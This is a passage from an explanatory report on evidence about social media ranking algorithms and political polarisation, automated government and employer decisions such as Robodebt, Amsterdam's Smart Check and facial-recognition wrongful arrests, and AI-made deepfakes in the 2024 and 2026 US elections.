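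The project's leaders said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. In UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), they suggested that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had been around for many years, or that people get information from many other places. Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so ranking could still influence what those friends passed on.

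Researchers later disputed the comparison group. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Meta's data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% during roughly the same period. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Some of the 40.9% difference may therefore come from the emergency changes, but we can't tell how much because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly.

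This criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarisation less, but limits it to the ranked feed that Meta had cleaned up for the election. Meta's usual feed might have polarised people more.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the Meta experiment, people saw less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content, and the effects may have cancelled out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw.

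Researchers recruited American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their ranked feed as it loaded. A large language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others for a week. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

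Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each shift with at least three years of the long-term rise in US partisan dislike. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

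Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This result counts against the popular explanation for why feeds are hostile. It suggests that ranking by reactions favours politics in general, and that the bus example may exaggerate how much it favours insults.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much longer trial, used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no significant effect on support for political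 violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

An effect this small could be due to chance, especially since the researchers tested ten main outcomes. That is less likely because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi's team had found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform changing its own ranking might have a larger effect.

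The trial also tested the common belief that making a feed less divisive inevitably drives users away. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The participants in the Meta and Piccardi experiments were already used to ranked feeds, so those experiments couldn't test what happens when people start using one. Gauthier and colleagues were able to test this on X, which in 2023 let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. That summer, they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished. Since 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment turned ranking on for some people and off for others.

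Turning the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but turning it on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone with median views past about 5 in every 100 people. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed.

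The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists, and it boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their feed if they went back to chronological order. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off after years of use may therefore keep seeing much of the content it introduced.

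This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. No participant switched in both directions, and the result for turning ranking on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

This mechanism helps explain why the experiments got different results. Meta's participants had probably already followed the accounts ranking had led them to, and a chronological feed kept showing those accounts. Piccardi's extension moved hostile posts down even when they came from accounts people followed, so it could reduce dislike where turning off the algorithm did not. The platforms also differ. About a third of the posts Piccardi's participants saw on X were political, while links to political news made up only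 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. These measures aren't identical, and Piccardi's team excluded people who saw very little politics, but changing the ranking affects less political content when most posts are about something else.

X's ranked feed did show people posts from the other side. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Both shares are low, but the chronological feed, which people had chosen for themselves, was more one-sided. It is doubtful that seeing more of the other side helps. Piccardi and colleagues cite one earlier field experiment in which seeing opponents' posts reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation.

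### What an owner can change

The X experiment found a conservative tilt while Elon Musk owned the platform, but that doesn't prove he caused it. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed. Even before Musk bought the company, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. A program that promotes posts that draw reactions will favour whichever side's posts draw more of them, even if nobody intends it. Evidence on the direction of the tilt is also mixed. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found less news in the ranked feed, though that news may have been more moderate.

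Musk's own prominence raises more suspicion. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the same users' ranked and chronological feeds at the same time, before Twitter became X. The ranked feeds concentrated attention on fewer accounts, and much of the difference came from Musk's account. But a celebrity's posts draw many reactions without special treatment, and outsiders can't tell from the feeds whether someone manually raised Musk's ranking score.

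Meta's emergency changes are better evidence that an owner can alter what millions of people see, since the company made them deliberately and at short notice. Meta later withdrew them, and Bagchi and colleagues report that some employees said it did so for the sake of growth.

Changes to ranking algorithms don't always have the expected effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in the visibility of news to Facebook's ranking. But *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that three ranking changes, including one in 2021 meant to show less politics, altered the number of political posts people saw by less than 1%. Posts from friends and non-political pages may have replaced some of the posts from news pages that people no longer saw.

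These companies therefore have control over what users pay attention to, but much less influence over their opinions. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in X's chronological feeds and 11% in its ranked ones. The changes in attitudes were a few points at most, and several careful experiments found none. A few points can still matter in a closely divided country, particularly when one company can apply the same change to all its users at once.

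### Who gets to check

Researchers can study ranking with or without a company's help, and both approaches have drawbacks. In the 2020 project, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the results, according to UT Austin. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

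Researchers who use browser extensions don't need the platform's permission, but they can reorder only what it sends to a desktop browser. Piccardi's team had to take hostile posts from other participants' feeds because it couldn't access all of X's posts. Outsiders also can't be sure what they are testing. X published source code for its algorithm in 2023, but a company can change its ranking during a study without telling anyone. Four years after the 2020 election, the timing and exact effects of most of Meta's 63 changes were still not public.

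Researchers were losing access to social media data when Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024. X and Reddit had become less transparent, and since 2022 Facebook had not updated the dataset the team used. The team thought the European Union's Digital Services Act could help independent researchers if regulators enforced it properly.

Even with better data, an experiment on a few thousand people can't show what happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone. Politicians, journalists and other frequent posters would learn which posts the new ranking promotes and write more like them, which could make the effects much larger than any trial has found. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes running experiments on open networks, where researchers don't depend on a company's cooperation. On Facebook or X, only the owner can test a change to everyone's feed, and it doesn't have to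 publish the result.

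## Automated decisions about benefits, policing and work

People can close a social media app if they dislike how it ranks posts, but they cannot opt out when a welfare office, police force or employer uses a program to help decide whom to investigate, arrest or dismiss. Governments used such programs long before ChatGPT, so courts and official inquiries have already examined several that went wrong.

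### From a record to a decision

Amsterdam built a program called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that might contain serious errors, and tried it on real applicants in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes how it worked. The program calculated a score from 15 facts about each applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, using patterns in the city's past investigations. Applications that scored above a threshold went to the enforcement department. One employee there checked whether the case really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. The threshold was 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Investigators could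 demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so an investigation was unpleasant even if it found no errors. Applicants could appeal the final decision.

Any of these steps can fail. The records may be wrong or cover the wrong period. A program that learns from past investigations can pick up the prejudices of the officials who carried them out. Staff may defer to the score instead of checking it (automation bias), which Amsterdam tried to prevent through training. An appeal is of little use to someone who can't find out which facts produced the score, or who has to prove that a debt doesn't exist.

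A fairly accurate fraud-detection system can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because fraud is rare. If 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
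| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claimants, or about 15%, committed fraud. The system's supplier could truthfully advertise that it classifies 95% of all claimants correctly, but an official who treated every flag as proof of fraud would be wrong about 85% of the time.

Raising the threshold means fewer honest claimants are flagged, but more fraudsters are missed. If raising it cut the share of honest claimants flagged to 1% and the share of fraudsters caught to 60%, then 38% of flags would be correct, and 400 fraudsters would be missed instead of 100. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If only 15% of flags are correct, a flag may be enough to justify a phone call about a missing document, but it can't justify stopping someone's rent money.

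### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used no machine learning. The Department of Human Services used it to look for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. According to the Australian Computer Society, the department divided the yearly total by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match the person's reports.

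That method works only for people with steady incomes. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report earning nothing. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

A compliance officer would probably have noticed the problem. Officers used to contact the recipient, examine the file and, if necessary, require information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department relied on the tax figure and left recipients to supply the details, according to the official inquiry's account reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. People who didn't respond faced debt collectors and could lose their tax refunds. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so some people would have needed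 pay records more than five years old.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the department sent debt notices to 526,000 people, according to ACS. It unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 of them (Mortgage Business gives both figures), and The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard that officials had ignored warnings about its legality. In 2023 the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In June 2026 a court approved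 a further settlement, bringing the government's total bill to about A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities used machine learning to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors, and the model could adjust itself as it processed more cases. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported from Amnesty's research. Nationality is not evidence of whether someone filled in a form correctly. But if officials check foreigners more often, they will find more of foreigners' mistakes, and a model that learns from those checks will keep flagging foreigners for more checks.

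Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). One mother, whose case Heikkila reported for Politico, at first thought her tax bill was a mistake that someone would soon correct. She spent nine years dealing with it and went through depression, burnout and a separation. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

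A parliamentary inquiry had concluded the month before that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Officials had demanded that families repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, and the courts had long allowed it. The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the law and the people applying it determined how those families were treated. An unbiased model would have exposed a different mix of families to the same treatment.

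### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam designed Smart Check with this scandal in mind. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the model, as well as postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

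The model was biased anyway, but the direction of the bias depended on how the city measured it. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
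| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken, so by the last measure it treated Dutch applicants worse.

Better programming can't remove this conflict, because it is mathematical. Suppose the fraud detector described earlier, which catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of honest people, also screened a second group in which 3% of people commit fraud. Honest people in both groups would face the same risk of a wrong flag, but 36% of flags in the second group would be correct, against 15% in the first. Unless a system is perfect, it can't have the same error rates and equally reliable flags for groups that break the rules at different rates. In Amsterdam's data, the percentages imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch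 ones had something worth investigating. That difference is uncertain, since the city admitted that its staff had labelled cases subjectively.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure in the table, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. In training, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

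The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The bias also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since more than half the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real claimants. Lighthouse has no clear explanation for the reversal, some of which may have been chance in a pilot of this size. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €535,000.

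Some critics would have objected even if the pilot had gone well, because testing for bias could not resolve their concerns. A council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city in 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government should judge people by predictions based on past behaviour at all.

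AI was only part of the problem in these cases. A ban on machine learning would have stopped the Dutch model and Smart Check but not Robodebt, which caused vast harm using division simple enough to do by hand. Smart Check was the most carefully built of the three, and it did far less harm because the city tested it, had several employees review each flag before a decision, and abandoned it when the results were bad. Machine learning does add problems, because it can pick up old prejudices that nobody wrote into the system and make decisions harder for the people affected to understand and contest.

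### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the faces most similar to the one in the picture, and it can do so even when the culprit isn't in the database. The people it wrongly matches therefore resemble the culprit, which makes its mistakes hard for a human to spot.

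In 2025, facial recognition software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car. Such a score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 86 days in jail and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denied that facial recognition had been the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up.

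A line-up is a poor check on a facial recognition match. Police place the person the software matched among photographs of people who look less like the culprit, so the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that such line-ups had contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests. In other cases an officer simply compared the culprit's picture with the photograph the software had found and accepted the match.

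By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 such arrests in the United States since 2019. The true number is probably higher, because cases come to light mainly when the person has a solid alibi and a lawyer. An error rate cannot be calculated from these cases, because nobody has published how many searches police run or how many lead to the right person. Witnesses also misidentify people when no software is involved. Most people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies that found more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old.

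Written rules have not been enough to prevent this. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, allowed officers to use face matches only as leads. In 2024 one of its detectives ran a picture of a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque through face recognition software, which linked it to a photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective told the court only that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail before prosecutors learned that he had been working in Nebraska on the day of the crime.

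He sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet ruled on the facts. Detroit and Indiana have stricter rules than Florence had. Detroit police, for example, can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition altogether.

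### Algorithmic management

Employers use software to schedule shifts, monitor staff, rate their work and help decide whom to discipline or dismiss. Researchers call this algorithmic management, and it doesn't always involve AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms for its 2025 paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. It found at least one such tool in 90% of American firms, in an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and in 40% of Japanese firms. Many managers said the tools improved their decisions, but some didn't know who was accountable for a tool's mistakes or couldn't follow its logic.

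These figures cover everything from simple scheduling programs to systems that rate employees, so they don't show how often software determines who loses a job. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites an HR Dive report that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help choose whom to lay off. It also mentions a complaint by Meta employees alleging that biased AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave. This could happen if a program counted absences without accounting for the reasons, because it would score a cancer patient the same as someone who skips work.

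There is less evidence of harm from automated decisions about work than from those about benefits or policing. Managers are unlikely to report that their own tools treat staff unfairly, and dismissed employees seldom see the scores the tools gave them.

### Are people better at deciding?

The case for automation begins with the fact that human officials can be prejudiced, tired or inconsistent. Amsterdam, unusually, tested its caseworkers for bias as well as its model, Smart Check. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to these caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

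One reason is that an automated system can affect far more people than one prejudiced caseworker can. Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. But a program is also much easier to inspect than a caseworker's judgement. Lighthouse Reports could compare versions of Smart Check and measure how each treated different groups.

Some evidence suggests that programs can predict better than experienced officials. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with a program's estimates of which defendants would fail to return to court. In simulations, judges who followed the program could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants without any more missed court dates. However, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and no judge used the program. When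 judges in Virginia did receive risk scores for sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019).

Smart Check looked about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests but lost that advantage in the pilot. A fair comparison therefore has to look at how the old and new ways of working perform in real use, including what officials do with the score.

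### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole by ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

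The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in public benefits, policing and employment. They must control the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act would probably not cover a European version of Robodebt, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude programs that only follow rules written by people. But the GDPR applies to automated decisions no matter how simple the calculation.

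California has a narrower law for workers, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on an automated system (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must confirm the result using the underlying records or other evidence, and the employer must tell the employee that it used the system. These rules apply from 1 July 2027 according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, but from 1 January according to its *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. The law doesn't cover hiring, unlike a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

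Much will depend on what "primarily" means, since an employer can claim that the software was only one factor. The protection also depends on the reviewer being willing and able to reject the software's result. In Florence, a detective compared the photographs himself before Osorio's arrest and swore that they matched.

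## Fabricated images, video and voices in elections

A deepfake can change the result of an election only if someone makes it, voters see it, and enough of them believe it and switch candidates or stay at home because of it. AI has made the first step much cheaper. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, told The New York Times that a scene that once cost $2 million to film can now be generated for about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The later steps haven't become easier to the same degree, because voters have limited attention and most already know which party they prefer.

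Deepfakes can also do harm without deceiving anyone, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit.

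Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely denying scandals, an effect known as the liar's dividend, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real politicians' scandals, and some then saw an invented statement from the politician calling the story false. The statement raised support for the politician if participants had only read about the scandal, but did little if they had seen it on video. The results appeared in early 2024, before good video generators reached the public. If people stop trusting video, such denials may work against video evidence too.

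### Predictions and results in 2024

Many people expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Greene (2025) cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned that organisations would use AI to spread fake or misleading information during the campaign.

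In the best-known case, voters received automated phone calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice on the eve of the New Hampshire primary. The calls told them to "save your vote" for the general election, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes this as the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting. A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

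PolitiFact says the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The false stories that spread most widely before polling day, such as the claim that immigrants were eating people's pets, did not depend on AI, because people were willing to pass them on without a realistic video.

Campaigns and companies had also held back. In a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact, campaigns said they had been wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and the public would react. According to Greene, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election. The Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed campaign professionals and concluded that company policies had helped prevent misuse, but warned that these norms were already breaking down. The mild outcome of 2024 was therefore weak evidence about what would happen when campaigns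 stopped holding back.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

They stopped holding back in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan research group that tracks political advertising, found only about $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Its running total for the midterms of 3 November 2026 grew quickly:

| Date of count | Ads identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
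| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the election | close to 300 | over $187 million |

The final figure is more than 3,000 times the one for 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Both figures are probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project searches news reports and on-screen disclaimers, and has coders look for signs of AI (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It can easily miss an ad that uses AI well and doesn't mention it.

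The total also includes ads that deceived nobody. The project's directors write in Salon that some ads contained realistic deepfakes of politicians, while others used AI only to improve the visuals or add a crowd. Cosmetic changes such as a brighter sky don't mislead viewers, although filling an empty hall with invented supporters does.

More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Democrats could have saved money in the same way, so this doesn't explain the difference. The Wesleyan researchers speculate that Democrats' support for regulating campaigns made them more reluctant.

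Some of the ads mixed truth and invention. In one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, a computer-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, then added "So true. So true", which the real Talarico never said. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner. Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

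El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers and Talarico beat Ken Paxton, in what CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* calls a landslide for the Democrats. In New York, the Republican Bruce Blakeman lost the race for governor after his campaign released an ad in which Governor Kathy Hochul promotes a "political delusion pill".

However, Senator John Cornyn, a well-known target of such ads, lost the Texas Republican primary to Paxton. During the campaign, an ad supporting Paxton showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Cornyn's campaign answered with an AI-made Paxton driving a convertible with two women labelled as his mistresses. Paxton's win doesn't show that the dancing ad helped him, just as El-Sayed's victory doesn't show that the ad about him had no effect.

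### Foreign operations and the problem of reach

US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence voters in 2026, but that their efforts seemed minimal overall. CNA's account of several operations suggests that most reached few real people. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew attention mainly from within their own circles, according to the analysis firm Graphika. A long-running Russian operation known as Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to publish and boost more than 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French politics. The number of posts doesn't measure how many voters read them.

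A Russian campaign in 2016 had the same problem without generative AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation that year. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 articles, which it placed in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The outlets already had readers, so the operators didn't have to build an audience. Most of the articles were about US-Iran relations, so they are poor evidence of an attempt to swing the midterms. But they do show that AI can help propaganda get past an editor, and that a platform that removes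 fake accounts would miss it.

### Why a quiet election proves little

After the election, strategists told KPBS that the AI ads had not moved voters much. They may be right, but nobody has measured the effect, and there is no way to see how the same election would have gone without the ads. Even if the "Celebrate 9/11" ad lost El-Sayed a percentage point, he still won, and it may have gained him votes from people who found it disgusting. Democrats were expected to do well before most of the ads appeared, and national discontent with the Republicans could easily hide small effects in either direction.

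The ads were also a poor test of the most worrying deepfakes, those that people could mistake for real recordings. An ad by Rogers that showed El-Sayed and his allies hiding inside a wooden horse worked like a cartoon, and no one needed to believe it. A programmer in Dallas told KPBS that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" about the AI ads he had seen, but couldn't remember what was in them. A plausible recording with false voting instructions, released the night before an election, would leave officials little time to correct it. If it spread through private messages, researchers might never see it.

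Some operations may still come to light. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) gives the example of Trump's 2016 campaign, which seemed to neglect data. The public learned only afterwards how it had used voters' social media data with the firm Cambridge Analytica. But safeguards may also have prevented harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up units to watch for election abuse after the government cut back its own teams in 2025. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that it was too early to say whether these safeguards had worked, and that researchers depend on the companies for the data.

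The same lack of data affects research on ads. Babwah Brennen, de la Puerta and Sanderson (2025), in *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, argue that greater transparency about AI-made ads would transform the study of their effects. If researchers knew which ads used AI and who had seen them, they could compare those voters with similar ones who hadn't. A campaign could measure an ad's effect more reliably by showing it in randomly chosen areas, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

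Saifuddin thinks the bigger danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey results in which election officials also worried about public trust, which was one of their main concerns along with the accuracy of AI-generated election content. KPBS reports a University of California San Diego centre's finding that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. That worry could increase the liar's dividend, because people who expect fakes have a reason to doubt real evidence.

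### Can people tell, and does it matter?

A 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, cited by The Straits Times, found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that deepfakes affect their opinions. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* adds that people overestimate their ability to spot them.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger compared deepfake videos of political scandals with audio and written versions of the same stories. Nearly half of their American participants believed the videos, but the other formats were about as convincing. This helps explain why the rumour about pets could spread so widely in 2024. It also makes counting deepfakes a bad way to estimate how much false information voters believe.

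Participants in the experiment also sorted real videos from fake ones. Party loyalty had little effect on how well they spotted the fakes but a large effect on whether they accepted the real videos. People are apparently quick to call a real recording fake when it suits their side, and the liar's dividend depends on this. The deepfakes in the experiment predate the current generation of video tools, so newer ones might outperform text, but the result about real videos does not depend on how good the fakes are.

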